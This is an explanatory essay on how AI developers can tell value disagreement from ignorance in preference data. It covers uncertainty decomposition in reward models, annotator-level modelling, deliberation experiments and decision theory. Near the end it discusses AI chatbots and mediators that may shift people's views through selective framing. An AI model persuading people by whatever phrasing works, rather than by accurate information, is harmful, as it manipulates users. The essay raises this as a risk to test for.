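A 4–0 vote leaves 0.10 bits of epistemic uncertainty, nearly as much as a 2–2 vote. So a developer who collects more votes only on questions that divided the first few annotators would overlook questions where four people happened to agree.

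### Near-certainty about a divided population

These methods detect ignorance only where the models disagree. If all the models share a false assumption, they can agree and still be wrong.

Suppose a developer assumes that everyone has the same values and that votes differ only because people make mistakes. The model gives equal starting probability to two hypotheses, "people prefer A" and "people prefer B". Under either one, each vote has an 80% chance of being right. Then 520 people vote for A and 480 for B.

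Each vote for A multiplies the odds on "people prefer A" by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each vote for B divides them by 4. After 480 votes on each side cancel out, 40 votes for A remain:

odds = 4^(520 − 480) = 4^40, or about 10^24 to 1

The model now assigns a probability of almost 1 to the hypothesis that people prefer A. It shows no epistemic uncertainty and predicts that 80% of future votes will go to A. Yet the population is almost evenly split. With the uniform prior, the 95% interval for the share that prefers A runs from 0.49 to 0.55, and there is about a 10% chance that a majority prefers B.

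The model would have behaved just as strangely if the vote had split 500–500. The odds would then be even, as they were before anyone voted, so its measured ignorance would be 0.28 bits after a thousand votes, the same as after none. Four more votes for A would move the odds to 256 to 1 in favor of one hypothesis.

Both hypotheses fit the data very badly. If 80% of votes went to A on average, a thousand votes would nearly always include between 750 and 850 for A. But the odds only compare the two hypotheses, so you can't tell from them that both fit badly. A third hypothesis, that each vote is equally likely to go either way, makes the recorded votes about 10^85 times as probable as "people prefer A" does.

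A Bradley-Terry model avoids this mistake because it can fit a 52% vote with a score gap of 0.08. But every such model assumes that each option has a single score. Five of them trained on thousands of Nadia's career choices would all repeat the earlier error of giving the better-paid orchestra job a 68% chance of being chosen over midwifery, instead of 50%, and their agreement would make the error look like knowledge.

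Models can also share a blind spot because they were trained on data from the same unrepresentative group. Five reward models trained on votes from the admissions chatbot's mostly high-income customers may all predict that students dislike reading about grants. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) trains the members of an ensemble under different assumptions about how future data might differ from the training data. This can make their predictions differ where an unrepresentative sample would matter.

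### Two estimates that rise and fall together

In practice, the two parts of the entropy decomposition are hard to tell apart even without an obviously false assumption. Mucsányi and colleagues calculated both for photographs, using twelve methods, and measured the rank correlation between them, which is 1 if both estimates put the photographs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the correlation was at least 0.78 for every method. On a smaller collection, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. The photographs with the most "epistemic" uncertainty would therefore be largely the same as those with the most "aleatoric" uncertainty.

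We should expect some correlation, because photographs that people find ambiguous are also rarer in the training data. The researchers used a related decomposition to estimate that this effect could produce a correlation of at most 0.45, so the methods themselves must cause much of the rest.

One reason is that a model with little data on a question can't reliably estimate how divided people are on it. The table of votes above is a small example, where the estimate of the aleatoric part starts at 0.72 bits before anyone votes and rises to nearly 1 bit. Neural networks also tend to spread their predictions more evenly when an input is unfamiliar. This raises the entropy within each model, so an unfamiliar moral question can look like a divisive one.

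Combining two methods designed for different purposes worked better. One measured how far a photograph was from the training data, and the other used an ordinary network's predicted probabilities. The two estimates had a correlation of only 0.15.

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) found that current uncertainty estimators for language models work well on questions with one clear answer but do little better than chance on ambiguous ones. That is a problem for developers who want to use them on disputed questions, which are often ambiguous.

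### Separate outputs for the average and the spread

Some recent designs try to avoid the correlation by giving each kind of uncertainty its own part of the network. *Separating Value Disagreement from Data Uncertainty in Pluralistic Preference Data*, a workshop proposal for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, does this for preference data. Its model has one output for the population's average preference and another that serves as a proxy for how much preferences vary. The two outputs learn along separate gradient paths, so training can correct one without adjusting the part of the network that produces the other. The model is also "credal", meaning that it uses a set of plausible probabilities instead of a single one.

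The proposal's abstract reports three tests and gives no figures for any of them:

- On synthetic data with known true values, the model ranked items by epistemic uncertainty substantially better than the baseline, without getting worse at estimating aleatoric uncertainty.
- On disputed items from HelpSteer3, its two estimates were much less correlated than the baseline's.
- In a preliminary simulation with held-out annotators, a rule for handling each item pointed in the predicted direction.

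The rule chooses between "collect more annotators" and "preserve disagreement". For the nursing-home question, a rule of this kind should call for more annotators after a 2–2 vote and for preserving the disagreement after a 200–200 vote.

The low correlation on HelpSteer3 doesn't show that either estimate measures the right thing, because replacing one of them with random numbers would also remove the correlation. The dataset also covers far more than moral questions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* describes over 40,000 samples that include science, coding and multilingual tasks, and a dispute over code may have nothing to do with values. The held-out annotators provide a better test, because they can show whether extra votes change the estimate on the items the rule selects for more annotation.

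*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build such a network for text classification. It gives the example of a restaurant review that reads "The waiter was efficient, I suppose." A model might be unsure about this sentence because it has rarely seen "I suppose", or because competent readers disagree about whether the sentence is praise. The paper's network makes five separate predictions and uses the variation among them to estimate the first kind of uncertainty, called epistemic. Another output learns to predict how much annotators disagree.

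On restaurant reviews, the aleatoric estimates from a small version of this network had a correlation of 0.74 with how often annotators marked an aspect of a review as "unknown", compared with 0.35 for an ordinary ensemble. Much of this gain is unsurprising, because part of the new network was trained specifically to predict annotators' disagreement. Its epistemic estimates were only slightly better than the ensemble's at flagging errors (a correlation of 0.25 against 0.20), and it was less accurate (68.2% against 71.1%).

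The preprint *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026) uses a different training target. It trains the epistemic output to predict the size of the model's own errors. This target has a flaw for questions that divide people. Suppose a model has learned from a million votes that the nursing-home question splits 50–50, and correctly predicts 0.5. If the training label is a single winning answer, recorded as 0 or 1, the error is 0.5 whichever answer won. The epistemic output would then learn to show high ignorance even though the model has nothing left to learn about the split.

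The preprint's two estimates had correlations of 0.05 to 0.08 across five datasets, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for the standard methods it tested. Part of this difference arose because training penalized the network whenever its two estimates were correlated. Without the penalty, the correlation in tests on restaurant reviews was between 0.12 and 0.23, which is still low.

They also sorted 500 factual questions, some of them ambiguous, into four classes and checked how accurate the model was in each:

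| Epistemic estimate | Aleatoric estimate | Proposed action | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Trust the answer | 119 | 76% |
| High | Low | Collect more data | 136 | 66% |
| Low | High | Send to human review | 127 | 83% |
| High | High | Abstain | 118 | 60% |

The model was more accurate where its epistemic estimate was low, as it should be. A standard method put only 105 of the 500 questions into the two middle classes, because its two estimates were usually both high or both low. But the researchers did not collect more data on the 136 questions labeled "collect more data" to check whether the model would improve, as the label implies.

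None of these designs can make dispersion a measure of values. Saravanan and colleagues point out that a better estimator cannot recover information that anonymous forced choices don't capture, so a rule that preserves the disagreement after a 200–200 vote might be preserving random answers.

### What changes when the model knows who is voting

Recording who is voting can reveal more than a better estimator can. Take the strict and lenient types again, equally common, who uphold a promise (answer A) 80% and 20% of the time. Suppose the model already knows these figures, and that a person's answers are otherwise independent. How it classifies the uncertainty about the next vote depends on whether it knows who is voting:

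| What the model receives | Total | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The question and the ID of a new annotator | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| The same, after one earlier vote for A | 0.90 bits | 0.72 bits | 0.18 bits |
| The same, after four earlier votes for A | 0.73 bits | 0.72 bits | 0.005 bits |

The first two rows describe the same population and the same prediction. Adding an annotator ID moves 0.28 bits from "irreducible" to "reducible", because the model can now learn which type the annotator belongs to. Four votes from the annotator remove nearly all of that reducible uncertainty. The remaining 0.72 bits come from people's own inconsistency. If everyone chose each option half the time, an ID would make no difference, and all the uncertainty would be irreducible.

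*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) tested this idea by giving each annotator a separate output in a shared network. These networks predicted individuals' labels for hate speech and emotions better than standard models did, and they predicted the majority label equally well. Their uncertainty also matched the annotators' disagreement more closely than traditional estimates did.

A later test in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) was less favourable. It compared three models on social-media posts that annotators had labelled as hateful, offensive or neither. The model with an output for each annotator was the least accurate on the disputed posts. However, its average confidence in mistakes at the boundary between hateful and offensive was only 0.495, compared with 0.710 for the model trained on majority labels. A model with an output for each annotator may have too few labels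 from each person to learn how they differ.

An ID also doesn't help the model with someone who has never voted. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) replaces IDs with written descriptions of people's values, and reports that they help predict individual ratings in ways that demographic groups do not. If Maria's profile mentioned that she is strict about promises, the model could start above 50% on her first vote.

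### Why researchers dispute the division

If adding a column to a dataset can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, the distinction may not describe anything real. A 2025 review in ICLR Blogposts argues that the popular definitions contradict each other and that a strict division into two kinds hinders many practical tasks.

Its clearest example is a learner that has ruled out all but two possibilities, which in the nursing-home question would be that everyone prefers A or that nobody does. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between the remaining models, it is at its maximum of 1 bit. But Wimmer and colleagues have proposed axioms under which it shrinks as the learner rules out possibilities, so here it must be close to zero. In their view, it is highest when every population share is equally plausible, a case in which the entropy formula gives only 0.28 bits. Other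 researchers define epistemic uncertainty by how far an input is from the training data, which gives no fixed answer in this example.

Each definition measures something a developer might want to know. If the only shares still possible are 0% and 100%, and both are equally likely, the next vote is completely unpredictable, but it will settle the question. If every share is equally plausible, the next vote will reveal much less, and the developer needs hundreds of votes for a precise estimate. Ranking questions by mutual information would put the first case at the top, which makes sense if votes are scarce, but the score wouldn't measure how many votes each question needed.

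The definitions of aleatoric uncertainty conflict as well. If the true relationship between an input and an outcome is a curve but the developer fits a straight line, even unlimited data will leave some error, which the review calls model bias. Some researchers define aleatoric uncertainty as whatever remains under the best model of the chosen kind, so they count this error as aleatoric. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that a developer can also reduce uncertainty by choosing a richer kind of model, which would make the error epistemic. The mistake about the 520–480 vote is a case of model bias. The model's report of no epistemic uncertainty was correct under the first definition, because more votes would not have helped, but under the second it left out most of the epistemic uncertainty.

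The distinction is even less clear for chatbots because they can ask questions. Suppose the daughter hasn't mentioned whether her father still remembers the promise. The chatbot's uncertainty about which answer she would prefer is irreducible given only what she has typed so far, but reducible if it can ask her. The review adapts this point from the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded that modellers choose whether to label an uncertainty "aleatoric" or "epistemic" to show whether they intend to reduce it.

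Under the review's recommendations, researchers can keep using the two words but should state exactly what they mean by them and build estimators for particular tasks or sources of uncertainty. One framework it cites lists eleven such sources in language processing alone.

### Watching which part shrinks

The division between the two uncertainties is easier to defend when it is relative to a particular model and supply of data. A developer deciding whether to pay for more votes wants to know how much they would improve the predictions, given the current inputs, kind of model and pool of annotators. That question has an answer whether or not the two uncertainties differ in any absolute sense. A second developer, who records annotator IDs, will divide the same variation differently, and both divisions can be correct.

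Defined this way, the claim can also be tested by training the model on a quarter of the data, then half, then all of it, and comparing the estimates. The epistemic part should shrink, while the aleatoric part should level off. When votes on a single question split evenly, each doubling of a reasonably large sample roughly halves the epistemic part. If an "epistemic" estimate stays high on questions with plenty of data, it is probably measuring ambiguity. An output trained on the model's own errors might do this.

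The preprint with the error-based output includes a check of this type, using one random seed. When the training data increased from a quarter of the set to all of it, the quantity tracked for the epistemic output fell by about 6%, from 0.687 to 0.646. In the single-question example, by contrast, four times as many votes would cut the epistemic part by about three-quarters. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the preprint's figure measures the size of a training signal, not the uncertainty estimate itself. For the same reason, the result is weak evidence that the estimate falls as it should with more data.

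The kind of data the developer adds also matters. Votes from new annotators on the nursing-home question reduce ignorance about what share of the population favours A. More answers from the same annotators reduce ignorance about who belongs to which camp, and votes on new questions help the model generalise to questions nobody has voted on. The developer can add one kind at a time to see which sort of ignorance an estimate responds to.

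The model that assumed everyone shared one set of values would also pass this test, since its epistemic uncertainty falls to zero as votes accumulate. The developer should therefore also compare a model's predictions with votes it did not see in training. A common score is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to each vote, averaged over the votes. If the model's predictions are right, this average should match the entropy of its predictions. After the 520–480 vote, the predicted average for the shared-values model is 0.72 bits. If 52% of the new votes go to A, the real average is 1.28 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit a model would score by always predicting 50%.

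New votes from the same pool of annotators can expose a false assumption in the model, but not a false belief about nursing homes that many annotators share, because that belief will probably be just as common among the new annotators.

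## Testing disagreement with facts, context and discussion

A developer who suspects that a vote split because of a false belief about nursing homes or an unclear question can correct the belief or clarify the question, then see whether the vote changes. This turns the philosophers' informed-preference test into an experiment. Any disagreement that remains is more likely to reflect a genuine difference in values than the original split was.

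Suppose 20% of annotators would hold the daughter to her promise whatever happens to people in nursing homes. Another 30% hold her to it only because they think people with dementia decline faster there, and the other 50% release her. The vote is 50–50. Now suppose every annotator reads and believes good evidence that people with dementia don't decline faster in nursing homes. The vote becomes 20–80, and the chance that two randomly chosen annotators disagree falls from 50% to 32%. Beliefs about decline can't explain the remaining disagreement.

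Some people change their answers for no particular reason, so the experiment needs a comparison group that reads something irrelevant between its two answers. The developer should also ask everyone afterwards what they believe about nursing homes. If half of the 30% distrust the evidence and keep their old belief, 35% of annotators will still vote to uphold the promise. Without that question, the developer would overestimate the share of annotators with a firm view on promises by 15 percentage points.

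Another intervention is to let people talk to each other. A discussion can supply facts and clear up misreadings that the developer did not anticipate. It also exposes people to arguments and social pressure, which makes it harder to tell why someone's answer changed.

### Groups of three with one dissenter

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) had 316 online workers discuss two kinds of text. The subjective task was to decide whether an Amazon review was sarcastic. The objective task was to decide, under official guidelines, whether a sentence stated that a certain person had lived or died in a certain place.

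The workers first labelled the texts alone. The software then put the workers into groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. They explained their labels in a text chat, came back for a second round of discussion, and privately chose either label or "irresolvable" as their final answer. The researchers counted a case as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same label. Some groups lost a member, which left two people who disagreed.

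The paper gives no overall resolution rate, but it models which groups reached agreement. Groups were less likely to agree if their members blamed the disagreement on personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence. Taste had the largest effect. If everyone in a group called the case subjective, the odds of agreement were about a ninth of what they were if nobody did. That would lower an 80% chance of agreement to 32%.

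People failed to agree on the cases they considered matters of taste, which looks like good support for using discussion as a test. However, the workers gave these reasons after the discussion, and failing to agree may have convinced them that the case was subjective. Whether the researchers had classed a task as subjective or objective did not significantly predict agreement, and the estimate pointed towards more agreement about sarcasm. Neither task asked about moral values.

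On the 25 sentences with known answers, workers were more accurate after discussing their labels than they had been alone. They also did better than two small comparison groups, one that only took a second look and one that also saw how others had voted. So the benefit seems to have come from the discussion itself.

Groups that reached agreement were not always right. They were more likely to be right if they blamed missing context for their initial disagreement, and more likely to be wrong if they thought the case needed an expert. Both estimates are very imprecise, but the pattern makes sense. People can settle a dispute about what a sentence leaves out by rereading it together, but discussion can't supply knowledge that all three members lack.

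### When context reveals a difference

More information can also increase disagreement. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, use a rating method that shows how this happens. Each rater marks a range of acceptable values on a scale instead of a single point. A wide range means that the rater is unsure, and ranges in different places mean that raters disagree. On a scale from 0 to 1, the item's ambiguity is the average width of the ranges. For disagreement, Chen and Zhang first calculate how far each rater i agrees with each other rater j:

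agreement of i with j = (share of i's range that j's range covers) − (width of j's range)

The subtracted width is the overlap they would expect if j's range were placed at random. To get the disagreement score, they add up each rater's agreement with the others, average the totals over the raters and reverse the sign. A score of 0 therefore means that the ranges overlap about as much as they would by chance, and a negative score means that they overlap more.

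Suppose Maria and Tom rate the nursing-home promise from 0 (fully binding) to 1 (not binding at all). At first they don't know whether the father still remembers the promise, so both mark a wide range. Then they learn that he has forgotten it:

| | Maria's range | Tom's range | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before they know | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Afterwards, if they have similar values | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
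| Afterwards, if their values differ | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the last row, Maria thinks that a promise binds even if the other person has forgotten it, and Tom thinks it doesn't. They held these views all along, but the missing fact hid the difference. (The score has a flaw, which the first two rows show. Maria and Tom agree completely in both, yet the score is lower when their ranges are narrower.)

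Chen and Zhang tested two interventions on 50 pairs of words, which people rated for similarity, and 50 Wikipedia comments, which people rated for toxicity. One intervention added context, in the form of an example sentence for each word or the comment that someone was replying to. The other, which they call deliberation, added guidelines. Separate workers discussed items on which their ratings differed and wrote guidelines for future raters, who then saw them in the instructions. Different people rated the items with context, with guidelines and with neither. The main results were:

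| Change compared with no intervention | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity of the most ambiguous tenth, with context | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Disagreement on the most disputed tenth, with guidelines | −22.2% | −11.2% |
| Disagreement on all items, with context | +2.06% | +3.54% |

A tenth of 50 items is only five. With about five raters per item, the highest-scoring items scored high partly because they happened to get unusual raters, so new raters would tend to produce lower scores even without an intervention. The other intervention provides a partial check, because its ratings also came from new raters. Context did not significantly reduce disagreement on the most disputed items, and guidelines did not significantly reduce ambiguity on the most ambiguous ones. This suggests that the interventions caused part of the reductions that did occur. The percentages for disagreement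 are hard to interpret, though, because a score of zero means chance-level overlap, not perfect agreement.

The increases in the bottom row are what we would expect if context revealed some hidden differences, but neither was statistically significant by the researchers' standard. Context can also make people less sure. The pair "bank" and "money" became more ambiguous after raters saw a sentence about someone sitting on the bank of a river, presumably because most of them had been thinking of a financial bank.

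The effect of the guidelines is also ambiguous because they could have either clarified the task or hidden disagreement. Under one guideline, statements about policies, as opposed to people, are not toxic. This would have helped raters who were unsure what "toxic" meant in the task. But raters who think a statement about a policy can be toxic may have followed the guideline too, and the data would then not show their view. Similarly, if people answering the nursing-home question were told that promises to parents are always binding, they might vote unanimously, but we would learn nothing about what they think of promises.

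Chen and Zhang also simulated a complete workflow, which used the ratings made with context for the most ambiguous tenth of items, the ratings made with guidelines for the most disputed tenth, and the original ratings for the rest. Average ambiguity and average disagreement fell in both tasks, but not significantly. The simulation was also biased towards success, because replacing the highest scores with new ones tends to lower the average even if the interventions do nothing. So there is some evidence that context and guidelines help with different problems, but not yet that assigning items to one or the other works better than leaving the items alone.

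### Discussion among citizens

Political scientists have used information and discussion on a larger scale. In James Fishkin's deliberative polls, researchers survey a representative sample of the public, give participants balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* describes such polls as strong on equality and careful discussion but hard to extend to large numbers of people.

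A change in opinion between the two surveys does not show that people disagree less. If support for a policy rises from 40% to 60%, many people have changed their minds, but the public is as divided as before. If support stays at 50%, either nobody changed their mind or equal numbers may have switched in each direction. To test for pluralism with a deliberative poll, researchers would need to follow individuals and check which disagreements remained.

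In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator with 5,734 people in the UK. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In groups of about five, participants privately wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements, a second predicted how each participant would rank them, and the system selected drafts by simulating an election. The participants ranked these drafts, wrote private critiques of the winner and received revised versions. They also rated their own positions before and after the session.

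In tests against human mediators, participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. But the researchers acknowledge that someone can endorse a statement as a fair summary without changing their view, so the position ratings are more relevant here. The researchers measured agreement in each group as the percentage on one side minus the percentage on the other. A 3–2 split scores 20 points and a 4–1 split scores 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, equivalent to one person across every five groups joining the majority. In one set of groups, the share with unanimous agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

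Merely reading other people's opinions did not have this effect. In 75 further groups, participants rated each other's opinions instead of the AI's statements, and their agreement did not change. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the AI's, so the effect may depend more on mediation than on whether the mediator is a human or an AI.

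The study did not test whether disagreement came from ignorance of facts. The AI did no fact-checking, and even the "virtual citizens' assembly" that the researchers ran with a representative sample of 200 people left out the usual expert testimony. Participants could learn new facts only if someone in their group had mentioned them. The assembly does show how changing opinions and shrinking disagreement can come apart:

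| Position | Support before | Support after | Chance that exactly one of two random participants supports it, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | 48% and 38% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% | 48% and 50% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | 49% and 49% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | 35% and 26% |

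The assembly became less divided over prisons and the minimum wage. Support rose by 12 points on asylum and 15 points on national pride, but participants remained about as divided as before on both. Views on Brexit did not change. The evidence for a real shift was strong for prisons and asylum but weaker for the other two positions in the table.

Two later experiments with AI facilitators, neither of them a replication of the Habermas Machine study, had contrasting results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), 879 people in groups of three divided real donations among charities, and the facilitators did not bring the groups significantly closer to agreement. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) used a task in which one candidate was the correct choice. Groups with an AI facilitator chose correctly 56.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% for groups on their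 own. This is roughly what we would expect if facilitators help people pool information but can do less about differences in what they value. But the studies differed in their tasks and what they measured, so the contrast is only suggestive.

### Why people may agree without sharing a view

People may give way in a discussion because they are outnumbered. Schaekermann and colleagues looked for this in 136 of the groups that began two against one. The majority's label won in about half of them, and the researchers concluded that their procedure discouraged groupthink. But the other half included groups that never agreed. Suppose the majority won in 68 groups, the dissenter won in 2, and 66 stayed split. The test would give the same result, even though the majority had won in 68 of the 70 groups that reached agreement.

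The researchers also found that groups of three were less likely to agree than pairs. This is evidence against simple conformity, because nobody in a pair is outnumbered. But the workers had a financial reason to agree. The researchers offered a 50-cent bonus for each case that the whole group answered correctly, so one holdout would cost everyone the money.

Agreement among experts can be hard to interpret even when they have plenty of time. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues asked three sleep technologists to classify recordings of sleeping patients into sleep stages. The experts then met to discuss 30 of the segments on which they had disagreed, with no time limit and the option to declare a case irresolvable. They reached unanimous decisions on all 30.

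Some of these disagreements had correctable causes, such as experts viewing the same signal at different scales. Others arose because a segment contained more than one sleep stage and the form allowed only one label. In those cases, the experts may have agreed on a convention without learning anything new about the patient. One expert's original labels matched the group's final decisions no better than chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.02), while the other two had kappas of 0.63 and 0.50. That expert may have misread most of the disputed segments or may have given way more readily than the others, and we can't tell which from the fact that the final decisions were unanimous.

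People may also agree because they are tired and want to finish. In their study of online workers, Schaekermann and colleagues partly guarded against this by giving extra labelling to anyone with few disputed cases, so that workers could not finish sooner by guessing what others would say. Confidence is also an unreliable sign of sincere agreement. The researchers cite Nemeth's study of jurors, which found that requiring a unanimous verdict made people change their assessments more often and report more confidence in the result.

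Persuasion is a harder problem because the people it affects may sincerely change their minds. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two trials with representative samples of Americans, the first on the war in Ukraine and the second on immigration policy. In the first, conversations with an AI chatbot reduced polarisation by 20 percentage points, and the effect lasted for a month. If the chatbot did this by supplying accurate and relevant facts, the earlier division rested partly on ignorance, but if it selected whichever facts and phrases worked best, the reduction would show only that it was persuasive.

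An AI mediator raises the same concern because developers train it to produce statements that people will endorse. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argued in 2025 that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. In the Habermas Machine study, support grew more often for a group's initial majority (in 29% to 32% of rounds) than for its minority (20% to 26%). The AI did take minority opinions into account. Minorities made up 29% of participants on average in the rounds with an initial disagreement, and their opinions had a weight of about 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

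Conformity also doesn't easily explain the asylum result. If 39% of people support a position and join random groups of five, only about 30% of the groups will start with a majority in favour of it. If everyone then followed their group's majority, overall support would fall to about 30%, but it rose to 51%. The researchers also checked whether people moved towards a position more often when the AI's statements leaned that way, and found no significant link. That makes it less likely that a crude political slant in the statements caused the shift. But the check measured only which side the statements took, and a statement in the middle can still make one side's arguments sound better.

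### Why a disagreement may survive a poor discussion

Maria and Tom may still disagree after a discussion because neither learned anything from it. Schaekermann and colleagues required only one comment from each worker per round, and one worker complained about one-word replies. They also cite Kiesler and Sproull (1992), who found that time limits reduced the number of arguments people exchanged and tended to polarise the discussion. Fifteen minutes may have been too short to change anyone's mind about Brexit, so the lack of change in the assembly is weak evidence that the remaining differences were in values.

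Low trust can have the same effect. Maria may reject an accurate summary on dementia care because she suspects the company that wrote it wants a more permissive chatbot. Tessler and colleagues note that some people also object in principle to a computer generating political ideas. These people may dismiss whatever an AI mediator writes.

The amount of talking is not a good measure of whether a discussion worked. Schaekermann and colleagues found that groups whose members wrote similar amounts were less likely to agree, and less likely to be right when they did agree. Perhaps the best discussions were those in which one person noticed a detail and explained it to the others. Or perhaps everyone kept writing when a dispute was hard to resolve.

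### Controls for a better test

Participants in a test of the nursing-home question should give their final answers in private. This helps with open social pressure, but not if someone defers to the group even in their own mind. The options should include "no preference" and "we can't settle this", and participants should receive the same pay whatever they choose.

A second private answer some weeks later can show whether the change lasted. If Tom agreed with Maria only to end the session, he will probably return to his old answer. The comparison group should answer again at the same time, since opinions also drift without discussion. But a change that lasts a month may still result from persuasion, as Walter's trial shows.

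Balanced information makes persuasion a less likely explanation. People who would uphold the promise and people who would release the daughter could both check the briefing before anyone else reads it. The developer could also measure the influence of presentation by randomly assigning participants to one of two mediators that use the same facts to argue for opposite conclusions. If 70% of participants uphold the promise when their mediator argues for it, and only 30% do when their mediator argues against it, the outcome depends mostly on how the mediator presented the facts.

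Comparing several independent discussion groups can expose local conformity. If a population were evenly divided between views A and B, and everyone adopted the majority view in their own group of five, every discussion would end in unanimity. A developer who observed only one group would conclude that the disagreement had been a misunderstanding. But across a hundred groups, about fifty would settle on A and fifty on B, leaving the population as divided as before. If a shared factual mistake had caused the original split, most groups given the same accurate briefing should have moved in the same direction. Groups given the same slanted briefing or persuasive mediator would also move together, so this comparison works only with balanced information.

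Finally, the developer should ask people about their beliefs as well as their answers. If two camps remain in most groups and are still there a month later, even among people who can correctly state what the nursing home research found and who read the question the same way, that would be much better evidence of genuine pluralism than the original vote. But the test would cover only the facts in the briefing. Some of the remaining disagreement might depend on beliefs about what home care costs, or about what the father would want if he understood his daughter's situation. Written explanations like those annotators gave in the inference study could help the developer decide which of these beliefs to test next.

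## What an AI should do with each kind of uncertainty

A developer has to choose how a chatbot answers the nursing-home question. Reply A holds the daughter to her promise, reply B releases her, and reply C suggests a compromise. A and B are each worth 1 to users who want that reply and 0 to users who don't. C is worth 0.6 to everyone. Two situations could lie behind the developer's data:

- In the shared world, all users want the same reply. The developer doesn't know which, and thinks A and B equally likely.
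- In the divided world, half the users want A and half want B, and the developer knows this.

Before anyone learns more, the average value per user in both worlds is 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.6 for C. A developer who must send everyone the same reply today, and who cares only about the average, should choose C in either world.

### What a question is worth

In the shared world, one user's honest answer shows what everybody wants. The chatbot can then give every user a reply worth 1 instead of 0.6, so the question is worth asking if its drawbacks amount to less than 0.4 per user. With a thousand users, the answer is worth up to 400 in total. Decision theorists call this expected gain from learning something before choosing the "value of information."

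In the divided world, the chatbot learns nothing new about other users from one user's answer. Sending everyone the reply that this user wants would give an average of 0.5, so C remains the best single reply and asking the question doesn't help. The chatbot can do better only by asking each user and giving each the reply they want. This raises the average to 1, but it takes a thousand questions and is worthwhile only if the burden of each is less than 0.4. Some decisions can't be made separately for each person. A hospital, for example, needs one rule for allocating kidneys. Even a personal reply can affect someone who had no say in it, such as the daughter's father.

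Unreliable answers are worth less. If a user in the shared world reports the common wish correctly 80% of the time, following that answer gives an average of 0.8, a gain of 0.2 over C. At 60% reliability, a single answer is worth nothing, because following it gives 0.6, the same as C. But two such answers agree 52% of the time, and when they do, they are right 69% of the time. Following them when they agree and choosing C otherwise gives an average of about 0.65. A developer who judged each weak answer on its own would therefore stop asking too early.

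I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under fairly broad conditions, free evidence cannot lower the expected value of a rational agent's choice. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, review the cases where this guarantee fails. In one, other people react to the information gathering itself. For example, users who know that their answers will set the reply for everyone have a reason to exaggerate.

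London and Mohseni then prove a similar result for people who are unsure about their own values. They model someone who splits an option into finer versions and sees how much each is worth. Suppose the compromise, C, could mean either paying for help at home or moving the father into care for part of each week. The developer expects one version to be worth 0.8 to everyone and the other 0.4, but doesn't yet know which. Until the developer finds out, C is worth 0.6; afterward, the developer can pick the version worth 0.8. If each round of refinement brings a smaller gain than the last, the best policy is to continue until the next round would take more effort than its expected gain is worth. This kind of inquiry is also worthwhile in the divided world, where asking one user to choose between A and B was not.

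### Whether the difference matters once learning stops

John Harsanyi's work offers an argument that when nobody can learn anything more, it no longer matters which world the developer is in. In the 1950s he proposed judging a policy from the position of someone with an equal chance of being any of the people affected. He also proved that if individuals and society both rank risky options by expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social value must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. In both worlds, reply A gives someone with an equal chance of being any user a 50% chance of 1 and a 50% chance of 0. A follower of Harsanyi can therefore say that the distinction between the worlds matters only because of what the developer might learn or do next.

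Others disagree when the value of C is lowered to 0.45, so that A and B each have a higher average value than C in both worlds. In the shared world, every user has reason to accept A, because it offers each of them 0.5 on average. In the divided world, the users who want B know that A will give them nothing. They would rather have C, and it is hard to see why other people's gains should make them consent to A.

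The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's approach cannot explain why people would toss a coin to decide who gets something that can't be shared. With a coin toss added, there are three cases, all with an average of 0.5:

| Choice | Each user's chance of getting the reply they want | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A in the shared world | 50% for everyone | Everyone gets 1 or everyone gets 0 |
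| A coin toss between A and B in the divided world | 50% for everyone | Half get 1 and half get 0 |
| A in the divided world | 100% for half, 0% for the other half | Half get 1 and half get 0 |

By Diamond's objection, the coin toss is better than simply choosing A, since the toss gives everyone a chance. Someone who cares about equal results would also prefer the gamble in the shared world to the coin toss. Harsanyi's formula ranks all three equally.

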